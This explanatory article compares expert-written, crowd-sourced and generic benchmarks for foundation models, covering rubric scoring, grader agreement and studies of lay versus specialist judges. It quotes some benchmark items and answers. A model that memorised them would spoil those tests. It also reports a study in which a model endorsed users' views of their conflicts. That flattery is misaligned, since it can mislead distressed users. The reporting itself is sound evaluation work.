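# Expert-written evaluations of foundation models compared with crowd-sourced and generic benchmarks

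## What makes an evaluation expert-written, crowd-sourced or generic?

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on a broad range of text or images, with many different uses. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers compare these models with benchmarks, which are standard tests with a rule for scoring the responses. Doctors, lawyers and scientists wrote the questions in some benchmarks. Others reuse existing exams or depend on the questions and opinions of thousands of ordinary users. People treat all these scores as evidence of what a model can do, but a high score can mean quite different things depending on who wrote the questions and who marked the answers.

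### Tasks, keys and rubrics

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics test, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems. The metric is exact match, which counts a response as correct only if it equals the stored answer. The stored answer is called the answer key, and a single question or task is called an item.

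A multiple-choice item can be very short. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the test now known as MMLU, includes a question about how many numbers are in the list running from 25 to 100. The options are 75, 76, 22 and 23. The correct answer is 76, because both ends of the list count. Anyone who only subtracts 25 from 100 will get 75. A program marks the item by comparing one letter with another.

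Open-ended items need more elaborate grading. In one task from *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025), a model receives the documents of a court case, on average about 114,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and has to write a summary for lawyers. No single string could serve as the answer key, so experts wrote a rubric, a list of 26 criteria for judging the response. The criteria include the cause of action (the legal ground for the suit), the statute or constitutional provision behind it, and the remedy sought. The grader compares the model's summary with a human-written one on each criterion. Ruan and colleagues say a proficient lawyer needs over ten hours to summarise a complex case, and the rubric alone took more than ten hours of expert work.

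### Five jobs, and who does them

Five jobs go into a test score. A specialist in the field may do all of them, some or none.

- Writing the task: someone composes the question, or picks the case, documents or conversation that the model has to deal with.
- Writing the answer key or rubric: someone decides what counts as a correct or a good response.
- Checking the item: a second person reads the question and key for errors and ambiguity.
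- Grading the response: a person or a program decides whether the response matches the key or meets each criterion. A language model that does this is a model grader.
- Setting the human baseline: people with stated qualifications take the same test under stated conditions, which gives a model's score something to stand beside.

In an expert-written evaluation, people trained and practising in the field write the tasks, answer keys or rubrics. In a crowd-sourced evaluation, many people who were not selected for their knowledge of the field supply the tasks, labels or judgments. A generic benchmark tests broad ability rather than the work of any one field, and is often compiled from exams or web text. An evaluation can be expert-written even if a machine does all the grading, because the label depends on who wrote the material.

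| Job | MMLU | Chatbot Arena | Humanity's Last Exam | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the task | Writers of existing exams and study material; students collected the questions | Users of the website | Specialists, mostly academics | The test's developers, with physicians |
| Writing the key or rubric | The same exam writers | Nobody; there is no key | The specialist who wrote the question | Physicians |
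| Checking the item | No separate specialist review | Automatic filters | Reviewers with graduate degrees | Physicians, for a shared set of criteria |
| Grading the response | A program that matches letters | The user who wrote the prompt | A model grader | A model grader |
| Setting the human baseline | Crowd workers, plus an estimate for experts | Nobody | Nobody | Physicians who wrote their own answers |

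MMLU is the standard example of a generic benchmark. Graduate and undergraduate students collected its 15,908 questions, in 57 subjects, from free sources online, including practice questions for the US Medical Licensing Examination. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, scored 34.5%. The figure usually given for experts, 89.8%, is an estimate, because no panel of experts sat the test. Hendrycks and colleagues used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile where they could find one (around 87% for the medical licensing exam) and made an educated guess for the other subjects.

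Chatbot Arena is the main crowd-sourced test of chatbots. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a free website, running since spring 2023, where a visitor types any prompt and reads answers from two models side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards. By April 2025 the site, now under the name LMArena, had collected over 3 million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). The organisers turn votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired contests that gives each model m a coefficient ξ:

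P(m beats m′) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_m′ − ξ_m))

Two models with equal coefficients each win half of their contests against each other, and a model whose coefficient is higher by 1 wins about 73%. The organisers choose the coefficients that best fit the recorded votes. The resulting scores rank models relative to one another but do not show whether their answers were correct.

The other two tests in the table also rely on specialists. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions with fixed answers, contributed by experts in over a hundred subjects, and excludes questions that leading models could already answer. HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote its rubrics, and GPT-4.1 grades whether a response meets each criterion.

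### Expertise as a matter of degree

Benchmarks do not always fit these labels neatly. MMLU counts as generic, yet people with medical training presumably wrote many of its medical questions. They wrote them for students preparing for an exam, and the people who selected them for testing AI were also students. Humanity's Last Exam counts as expert-written, but Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. The answer key for a hard question could therefore depend on one specialist's judgment until later audits and error reports.

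The word "expert" can cover different levels of expertise. When Chiang and colleagues checked Chatbot Arena votes against expert opinion, the experts were graduate students at Berkeley. They spent three to five minutes on each comparison and looked up facts, so they were more careful than a casual visitor to the site. Using practising specialists in the subject of each prompt would be a different standard.

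The share of expert work can vary between tasks in a single benchmark. In the benchmark that contains the court-case summaries, experts developed the rubrics for six of the eleven tasks, while Ruan and colleagues refined and extended existing evaluation protocols for the other five. Models do much of the remaining work. For most tasks, GPT-4o extracts the content for each checklist point from the human-written text, another model extracts it from the response being tested, and GPT-4o then judges whether the two match.

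Published descriptions often don't make clear whether an evaluation is expert-written, crowd-sourced or generic. Bean and colleagues' review of conference papers from 2018 to 2024 found that researchers handcrafted at least some new items for 43.3% of the benchmarks, reused earlier benchmarks for 42.6%, and took items from human exams and other existing sources for 38.2% (the shares overlap). The term "handcrafted" does not indicate the item writers' qualifications. Only 32.4% of the articles compared models with a human baseline.

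### Reliability, validity and agreement

A test is reliable if it gives consistent results. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems in which people work with AI, distinguishes three kinds of reliability: stability over time, equivalence between versions of a test, and consistency among a test's parts. When people or models do the grading, inter-rater reliability also matters, meaning whether two graders would give the same verdict.

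A test can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a score reflects the ability the test is supposed to measure, and predictive validity is how well the score predicts results in real use. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) gives the example of emotional understanding. Chatbots with more of it should get better user reviews, and a researcher can check whether they do.

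Exams made for people can be poor tests of models, as an example from Bean and colleagues shows. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score would therefore not predict how well it solves the same kind of problem with large numbers, which have been difficult for language models. Re-marking the answers would not reveal this flaw, because the marks would be the same. Just over half (53.4%) of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

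Agreement between graders is easier to put a number on. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It flatters them, because two people who handed out verdicts at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

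Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians each label 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal and agree on 17 (85%). One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%. If both labelled at random at those rates, they would agree on "abnormal" in 13.5% of cases (0.30 × 0.45) and on "normal" in 38.5% (0.70 × 0.55), or 52% in all. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69.

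Correcting for chance lowers the agreement score more when one label dominates. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had three language models sort rubric criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones. Raw agreement was 80%, not far below the obstetricians' figure. But the models called most criteria normative, so they would have agreed 65% of the time by chance, and kappa (in a version for more than two raters) was only about 0.43.

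In Chatbot Arena's check on its own voters, Chiang and colleagues found raw agreement of 73% to 83% between the crowd and graduate students, and of 79% to 90% between one student and another. They did not report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. All the battles in the check involved GPT-4-Turbo, at that time a much stronger model than its two opponents, and every group of judges gave it a win rate above 75%. Two judges who each picked GPT-4-Turbo at random 80% of the time would agree on 68% of the battles, so the reported figures are weaker evidence for the quality of crowd votes than they first appear.

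### From crowd labels to specialists

In the 2010s, researchers who wanted a large language test usually paid crowd workers to write or label it. SQuAD, a reading test from 2016, contains more than 100,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia passages. The job required careful reading but no special training. GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, drew partly on datasets of this kind. The best models passed the human score on GLUE within a year and were roughly level with people on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, about a year after its release. Models had needed over 20 years to reach human performance on older tests such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and Switchboard (telephone speech), according to NLP News' *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation*. A test has reached saturation when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them.

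In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues built MMLU around subjects that people must study to learn, using exam questions because they were easy to get. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while smaller versions scored close to chance. The paper called the test "likely to be an enduring and informative goalpost", but by early 2025 the leading models scored above 90%.

Another weakness of public tests is contamination, where a model's training data includes test items or answers. This can raise the model's score without improving the ability being tested. Developers can also tune their models towards a popular test. NLP News describes a comparison in which some Mistral and Phi models scored about 10% lower on a new set of GSM8K-style problems than on GSM8K itself.

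From 2023, researchers tried two new approaches. Chatbot Arena continuously collected new prompts from the public, so it had no fixed set of questions that could leak. Other groups relied on specialists. GPQA (2023) tests graduate-level science, LAB-Bench (2024) tests biology research, and FrontierMath (2024) tests advanced mathematics. Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench followed in 2025.

Models did far worse on Humanity's Last Exam than on MMLU, scoring between 2.7% and 13.4% in the exam's first results, when MMLU scores were close to the ceiling. By early 2026 the top score on the exam's public leaderboard was about 38%, according to *Watson & Holmes* (2026), and stronger models have appeared since. The question writers' expertise is not the only reason for the gap between the two tests. Most questions in Humanity's Last Exam require an exact answer, whereas MMLU offers four options,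 and the exam's questions were new when models were first tested on them. The organisers had also removed questions that leading models could answer, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design. Crowd workers' questions would also have produced low scores if they had been filtered in the same way.

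## How is an expert-written test built and scored?

To build an expert-written test, the organisers have to find specialists, get usable questions from them and make sure that the stored answers are right. They may also leave out questions that models can already answer, as the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam did. The method depends mostly on the kind of response the test asks for. When every question has one short correct answer, most of the effort goes into showing that the answer is correct and hard to find. When the response is an analyst's report or a legal opinion, the experts have to decide what a good one contains and how much each part is worth.

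### GPQA: trying the questions on people

David Rein and colleagues built GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") in 2023. "Google-proof" means that a person can't find the answer just by searching the web. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions. The main version has 448 questions, each with four options.

One of GPQA's creators describes the procedure in an NYU blog post. Each question went through five steps:

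1. A specialist wrote the question.
2. Another specialist in the same field tried to answer it and commented on it.
3. The writer revised it, once.
4. A further specialist in the field tried to answer the revised question.
5. Three skilled people from outside the field tried to answer it, with unrestricted access to the web.

The team offered the outsiders large bonuses for correct answers, and the outsiders spent an average of more than 35 minutes on each question. They got 34% right, according to the summary of GPQA in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). The specialists got 65% right, and random guessing would have got 25%.

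The team read all the specialists' responses and found that in a quarter of the cases where a specialist disagreed with the question writer, the specialist had described making a mistake. Counting those answers as correct adds about 9 points (a quarter of 35%) to the specialists' 65%, which gives 74%, the other figure people often quote for experts on GPQA.

Agreement between the specialists and the writer is evidence that a question has a correct answer. If the writer had made an error or worded the question ambiguously, another specialist would often have chosen a different option. Two people guessing at random would both match the writer's answer only one time in sixteen. If outsiders still answer incorrectly after half an hour with a search engine, the question probably requires training in the field. A low score from outsiders would be weak evidence by itself, because people also score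 badly on questions that have no correct answer.

Lucky guesses make the gap in knowledge between specialists and outsiders look smaller than it was. If everyone either knew the answer or picked one of the four options at random, a group that knew a share k of the answers would score k + (1 − k)/4. On that assumption, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the specialists about 53%, or 65% if the questions specialists admitted missing through a slip count as known. These figures are rough because test-takers can often rule out an option or two.

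GPQA shows quite directly that people need expertise to answer its questions, but it does not show that they need expertise to write a good test, because Rein and colleagues had no comparison set of questions written by non-specialists.

Most published GPQA scores come from a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. A question qualified if both specialists chose the writer's answer, or if one did and the other had made a clear mistake. Most of the outsiders also had to get it wrong. Even these strict criteria didn't remove every flaw. The NYU post discusses a physics question about Kraus operators, which describe how noise changes a quantum state. One specialist admitted to a careless mistake and liked the question. The other pointed out that its wording was wrong, because the operators belong to the noise process and not to the state. The wording stayed because the single round of revision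 was already over.

GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when GPQA came out, not far above the outsiders' score on the whole set. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 96.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* reports that the company has stopped running the test on new models because it is saturated. A question that a person can't answer with half an hour of Googling can still be easy for a model trained on much of the scientific literature.

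That 96.3% is not comparable with the specialists' 65%. Artificial Analysis prints the 65% next to the Diamond questions, but according to the NYU post it comes from the complete set, before any filtering. LabIndex, an online catalogue of benchmarks, lists 81.3% for experts on Diamond. Rein and colleagues chose the Diamond questions partly by whether these same experts had answered them correctly, so a new panel of specialists would probably score somewhat lower.

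### Humanity's Last Exam: trying the questions on models

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI organised Humanity's Last Exam. They invited questions from around the world and offered prize money and co-authorship of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Contributors had to submit each question with its answer, a detailed explanation of the solution, and their name and affiliation.

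The answers had to be short and easy to check. About three-quarters of the questions require an exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice with at least five options. One question, for example, asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail muscle supports. The organisers told reviewers to reject questions that required a proof or an explanation.

The version of the paper published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), gives the numbers at each stage:

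| Stage | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to enter a question | Over 70,000 | |
| Submissions that the models failed | About 13,000 | 19% |
| Candidates after expert review and revision | 6,000 | 46% |
| Questions in the public test | 2,500 | 42% |

The difficulty filter, which kept a question only if chosen models failed it, made the largest cut before any reviewer had seen a question. The submission system tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and tested text-only questions on o1-mini and o1-preview as well. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass with one correct answer, because a model might have guessed. If six models guessed at random among five options, all six would be wrong only 26% of the time, so requiring every model to fail would have removed about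 three-quarters of the questions that no model could answer without guessing. Allowing one correct answer lets about 66% of such questions pass.

Contributors could see when a model had answered their question correctly, and could then change the question. If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to adjust details such as the number of options. The 70,000 attempts therefore probably include many repeated tries at the same question. Some of the exam's difficulty also comes from adjusting questions until six particular models failed. A question with a wrong answer key could easily pass the filter, because a model that gave the true answer would be marked wrong.

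Phan and colleagues recognised that a question may stump models without testing advanced knowledge, so they added two rounds of human review. In the first round, people with graduate degrees chose questions from their own fields, scored them from 0 to 5 and wrote feedback for the contributor. Each question received one to three reviews. Reviewers gave a zero to questions about morality and to anything they could easily find on the web, and they asked for questions about law to include a date, because laws change.

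For the final round, the organisers picked the reviewers who had given the most thorough feedback and trained them to select the best questions. These reviewers read the earlier comments and scored each question from 0 to 6. They marked down artificially hard questions, such as those that were difficult only because they required a long calculation and the models had no calculator. The organisers then gave final approval.

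Phan and colleagues allowed a few questions on film and television trivia, riddles and chess, as long as they were difficult. Some of these are hard because they depend on obscure facts, and answering them correctly is weak evidence of professional expertise.

Reviewers could pass a long solution without checking all of it if the answer looked like a possible response to the question, and they could mark the question "unsure" if they had doubts. GPQA's specialists had to give their own answers, which revealed any disagreement with the answer key.

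The organisers also handled web searches differently from Rein and colleagues. They compared models with and without a search tool. When a model answered correctly only with the tool, a person examined the question and removed it if the answer was easy to find.

Finally, the organisers kept some approved questions private. Anyone, including the companies that train models, can read the 2,500 public questions, and copies can end up in training data by accident. A model that has memorised the public answers should do noticeably worse on private questions of similar difficulty than on the public ones. The organisers later built a second private set from thousands of late submissions. The *Nature* paper separately lists models released after the questions became public, since their developers could have used the questions.

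### XpertBench: turning daily work into a task

GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam both depend on answers that are easy to mark. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, argues that the familiar format of text-only, easily graded problems that experts can solve in several hours is now obsolete. It suggests, among other things, accepting outputs that are harder to grade. Professional work often produces such outputs, and a rubric is one way to mark them.

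ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, had over 1,000 experts contribute to XpertBench, a test with 1,346 tasks (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Education has the most tasks (329), followed by engineering and applied sciences (275), finance (244) and law (215), while healthcare has only 75.

ByteDance recruited the experts through its own data platform, by direct registration, personal referrals and outside suppliers. Every expert had at least three years of practical experience. About 61% had ties to leading Chinese universities, and the group held 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences. The tasks reflect this background. The paper's law example requires knowledge of the Chinese Civil Code, so a lawyer trained elsewhere might do badly on it.

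To qualify as task writers, candidates took an exam in their own field and then did a trial piece of work under the same instructions as the real project, because credentials alone were not enough. At least one senior specialist reviewed the trial and accepted it, returned it for revision or rejected it. This process checks both subject knowledge and the ability to write tasks, since a good accountant may still write unclear questions.

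The experts who passed then received training on how a professional task differs from an exam question. An exam question in finance might ask what a book-to-bill ratio is (new orders divided by sales). In the paper's finance example, the model takes the role of a senior analyst at a credit rating agency and has to compare the defence companies Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for the rating committee. It has to find the sales and order figures in the annual reports, calculate the ratio for each company, compare their profit margins and cash flow, and explain why their results differed.

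Each expert could submit up to three tasks, so a few prolific writers could not dominate the test. For each task, the expert had to describe the work situation, supply the background material and state what the finished product should contain. The expert also wrote a reference answer to show the expected standard.

An internal panel of experts then selected tasks that were common in the profession but hard for current models. The tasks also had to be open-ended but have success criteria clear enough for objective marking, so the panel dropped those that depended on subjective preference. The sample therefore leaves out the easy parts of professional work and the most contestable judgments. Liu and colleagues describe the initial pool only as "over 1,000" prompts, so the share that the panel rejected is unknown.

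### Writing the criteria

For each selected task, a language model (Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro) drafted a rubric from the task and the expert's reference answer. The expert who wrote the task, or another in the field, then revised the draft and worked out the detailed criteria. The experts decided what went into the final rubric, but the model's draft may have influenced which criteria they considered.

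Each criterion had to cover a single requirement, name the specific content required, and be something a grader could mark as true or false. "Analyses profitability well" would fail all three conditions. One criterion in the finance rubric is instead that the response names "Missiles and Fire Control" as Lockheed Martin's segment with the highest operating margin in 2023. Another is that the response puts that margin at 13.7%, give or take 0.3 percentage points. Most tasks have 15 to 40 criteria, and the average is 17.

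Experts labelled each criterion essential, important or optional and gave it a weight from 1 to 10. At least one other expert in the field reviewed every criterion and its weight, and sent back those that fell short. Senior experts also spot-checked about 30% of the tasks.

The finance rubric gives most of its points for facts. Eight of its 12 criteria, worth 74 of the 105 points, require a correct figure or the name of a business segment, so a response that met all eight but explained nothing would score 70%. The other four, including the one for the concluding summary, require interpretation and are worth 31 points together. The demand for objective criteria probably shifts points towards facts, because it is much easier to write a true-or-false statement about a profit margin than about the quality of an argument.

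### From criteria to a score

Once the grader has marked every criterion, the score is:

score = (points of all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

In XpertBench every weight is positive, so the score is the share of available points that the response earned. Other rubrics, including those in HealthBench, also contain criteria with negative points, which describe faults. A response "meets" one of these criteria by committing the fault.

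Suppose that a tenant asks for advice about an eviction notice, and a lawyer writes this (invented) rubric:

| Criterion | Points | Met by the response? |
|---|---|---|
| States the deadline for replying to the court | +10 | Yes |
| Lists the documents the tenant should collect | +5 | No |
| Uses language a non-lawyer can follow | +3 | Yes |
| Tells the tenant to stop paying rent | −8 | Yes |

The response earns 10 + 3 − 8 = 5 points. The available positive points add up to 18, so the score is 5/18, or 28%. Without the penalty, it would be 13/18, or 72%.

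The penalty can also change which response scores higher. A cautious response that lists the documents in plain language, but leaves out the deadline and says nothing about rent, scores 8/18, or 44%. That is lower than the fuller response's score without the penalty, but higher than its score with the penalty.

The denominator includes only positive points, so a response with every merit and no faults scores 100%. If the −8 were included, the denominator would be 10 and a perfect response would score 180%. A response that earned no positive points and gave the bad advice about rent would score −44%, unless the test's designers set a minimum of zero.

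XpertBench instead awards points for avoiding faults. Its law example has 13 criteria worth 7 points each, and three of them say what the response must not do, such as confusing a pledge of unpaid invoices with a transfer of them. Taken literally, a blank page would satisfy all three and score 21/91, or 23%. If the tenant's rubric worked this way, with 8 points for not telling the tenant to stop paying rent, the response with the bad advice would score 13/26, or 50%, compared with 28% under the penalty. A blank page would score 31%, compared with zero under the penalty. Two rubrics based on the same professional judgments can therefore give quite different scores.

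### What weights and penalties can express

An answer key with a single correct answer gives every wrong response the same score. In GPQA, a chemist who makes a small slip in the final step and a person who guesses wrong both get zero for the question. A rubric can give partial credit. It can also weight errors by severity, so that missing a court deadline loses more points than using a legal term the client won't understand, and some advice scores lower than no advice. Professionals' judgment enters the score most directly through these weights.

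Weights matter more when they are further apart. XpertBench's experts could assign any weight from 1 to 10, but the rubrics printed for finance, law, education and science use only 7s and 10s, and the law rubric uses only 7s. With equal weights, the finance response that supplied every figure and no interpretation would score 8/12, or 67%, close to its weighted 70%. In these examples, the choice of criteria affects the score much more than the weights do.

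Adding up points also lets a long response offset a serious error with many small merits, even though a supervising lawyer might refuse to send out a letter containing that error. A very large penalty would prevent the offset, but only for errors the rubric's writer anticipated.

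## What do crowd-sourced and generic tests miss, and what do they catch?

Crowd-sourced tests produce a lot of data cheaply. But hurried writers can leave clues to the correct answer in their questions, and readers without training can accept errors that a specialist would notice. On some tasks, though, a group of non-experts does as well as an expert, and some failures of AI models are easiest to see on questions that anyone could answer.

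### Clues in crowd-written questions

In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It must classify the hypothesis as definitely true given the premise (entailment), definitely not true (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in two large datasets for this task, SNLI (2015) and MultiNLI (2018). For each premise, which in SNLI was a photo caption, a worker wrote one hypothesis of each type.

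In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each hypothesis, without the premises. The task should be impossible without the premises, but the classifier scored 67% on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label would score 34%. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 54% and 52%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

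The workers had taken shortcuts, and each type of hypothesis had its own. One caption describes a woman who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The worker's three hypotheses show the pattern:

| Correct label | What the worker wrote | The shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock | Make the details more general |
| Neutral | The woman is selling the sticks to help provide for her family | Add a purpose |
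| Contradiction | The woman is not taking money for any of her sticks | Add a negation |

A classifier can therefore learn that "not" and "nobody" suggest contradiction, and that words such as "animal" and "outdoors" suggest entailment. The word "cat" also suggested contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Length was another clue, since half of the neutral hypotheses in SNLI had nine or more words, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.

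If the classifier recognised some hypotheses from their clues and guessed the rest at the 34% rate, the clues revealed the answers to about half of the questions in SNLI and more than a quarter of those in MultiNLI. To see how much the clues had helped real models, Gururangan and colleagues retrained three leading systems of the time and split the test questions by whether the simple classifier had answered them correctly. The best system scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the questions that the classifier could answer without the premise, and 72.7% on the others. The system had learned something about inference, but less than its overall score suggested.

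Deleting the easy questions might not solve the problem. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would leave the word only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, which would be a new clue to the answer.

It isn't clear how much the workers' lack of expertise contributed to this. Understanding a photo caption takes no special training. The researchers' instructions for SNLI included an example about two dogs running through a field. Its entailed hypothesis mentioned "animals outdoors", and its neutral one added that the dogs were running to catch a stick. Workers who copied the example would have produced the same clues. Specialists writing thousands of hypotheses from these instructions might have done so too, but Gururangan and colleagues had no specialist-written set to compare. The makers of an expert-written multiple-choice test can run a similar check by giving a model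 the options without the question.

### Crowd and professional ratings of the same translations

Machine translation offers an unusually direct comparison of crowd workers and specialists as judges, because both groups have rated the same output on the same scale. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, used translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. They took 1,418 segments (roughly, sentences) translated from English into German and 2,000 translated from Chinese into English. For each language pair they compared ten versions, including three human translations into German and two into English. They collected three sets of ratings:

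- Crowd workers scored each segment from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar).
- Professional translators scored the same segments on the same scale.
- A separate group of professionals marked every error they found, up to five per segment. A major error cost 5 points and most minor errors cost 1. A segment too garbled to analyse cost 25.

The competition's own ranking gave Freitag and colleagues a fourth set. These are some of the positions for Chinese to English:

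| Version | WMT's ranking | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation A | Not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human translation B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| DiDi NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| DeepMind | 6 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

WMT ranked human translation B last of the nine versions it rated, but both groups of professionals ranked it above every machine. Translation B had 3.6 error points per segment, compared with 5.0 for VolcTrans, the best machine. Someone who relied on the WMT ranking would have concluded that machines had overtaken a professional translator.

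WMT's ratings differ from the professionals' in more than the raters' expertise. For Chinese to English, WMT's crowd workers compared each translation with a human reference translation in English, not with the Chinese text. For English to German, WMT used researchers and translators, so crowd workers did not cause its odd results there. The two sets of ratings on the 0–6 scale are a better test of the effect of expertise, although the professionals rated each segment three times and the crowd only once.

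The crowd ranked the translated versions much as the professionals did for English to German, but not for Chinese to English. The rank correlation between the two groups (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) works out at about 0.94 for English to German and 0.33 for Chinese to English. This is probably because the German versions differed more in quality. The professionals' average scores ranged from 3.32 to 5.16 for English to German, but only from 3.89 to 4.34 for Chinese to English. The crowd's scores for its top eight Chinese-to-English versions were within 0.12 points of one another, so chance may have decided some of their positions.

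Crowd workers also scored more generously. They gave the weakest German version 4.85 out of 6, while the professionals gave it 3.32. Most of the major errors that professionals marked concerned accuracy, especially mistranslated words and phrases. Readers can miss these errors in a fluent sentence if they don't check it carefully against the original.

One German version was a human translation that linguists had reworded as much as possible. The professionals ranked it third, behind the two ordinary human translations, and the crowd ranked it fifth, behind two machine translations. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. If so, adding more crowd workers would not correct the error and would make the result look more certain.

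Earlier studies supported crowd ratings of translations, but they tested older, weaker systems. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) warns that those findings may not apply to better systems. Anyone can spot a garbled sentence, but as systems improve, the remaining errors are harder to see, so raters need more skill to tell two systems apart.

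### Errors that lay readers accept

Readers of chatbot answers about medicine and mental health face a similar problem, because current chatbots write fluently about both. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied about 9,000 GPT-5.6 responses to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

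Chi and colleagues examined whether a response endorsed the poster's view of events, for example by agreeing that a partner was to blame. The model did this less often when responding as a therapist than as a friend, and more often offered another way of looking at the situation. Lay readers nevertheless rated the friend and therapist responses as similarly helpful and desirable.

The lay readers also judged whether each response endorsed the poster's view. Their majority vote caught only 60% of the cases that both clinically trained raters had identified. When there was no endorsement, the vote was correct 86% of the time. Suppose that 30 out of 100 responses contain an endorsement. At these rates, lay readers would miss 12 of them and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 70. Their total of about 28 would look almost right despite these errors.

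This comparison is stronger than most because both groups judged the same behaviour. But Chi and colleagues did not track what happened to the people who wrote the posts. Their concern that endorsement could worsen conflict or distress is plausible, but their data can't confirm it.

Lay readers can also miss that a reply is dismissive. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares how crowd workers and communication experts rate replies to people with troubles. In 48% of the conversations where a reply was dismissive by the experts' median rating, at least one crowd worker thought it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. The 48% is partly a result of counting cases where even one crowd worker disagreed, since a larger group is more likely to include someone with an unusual reading.

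The clearest numbers on medical facts come from *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-3, an old model, on 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to the public. Four physicians judged 44% of GPT-3's answers to be of low accuracy. Lay readers, who did not know where each answer came from, called 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, compared with 95% of the high-accuracy answers and 81% of the answers written by doctors.

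In one of the published questions, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. The doctor's answer was no. The trapped air usually comes from a collapsed lung, and doctors treat it by placing a drainage tube between the ribs. GPT-3's reply sounds properly cautious, so a reader would have to know the cause of the condition to see the problem.

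Knowing the source of an answer also biased the physicians in this study. When Shekar and colleagues told physicians which answers came from AI, they rated those answers well below the doctors' answers for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians rated the same material without labels and found no significant difference between the two. Some answers may therefore have ended up in the low-accuracy group partly because the physicians knew AI had written them. Specialists can see errors that lay readers can't, but a fair test still has to hide the source from them.

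*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five physicians and ten lay people rated the models' answers to 30 questions from Reddit's AskDocs forum. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the models, with ChatGPT highest on accuracy and completeness and lowest on potential harm. The lay readers rated all three about equally well. But the physicians scored accuracy and harm, while the lay readers scored trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice, and the models may really have been equally easy to understand. With so few raters, the result is weak evidence at most.

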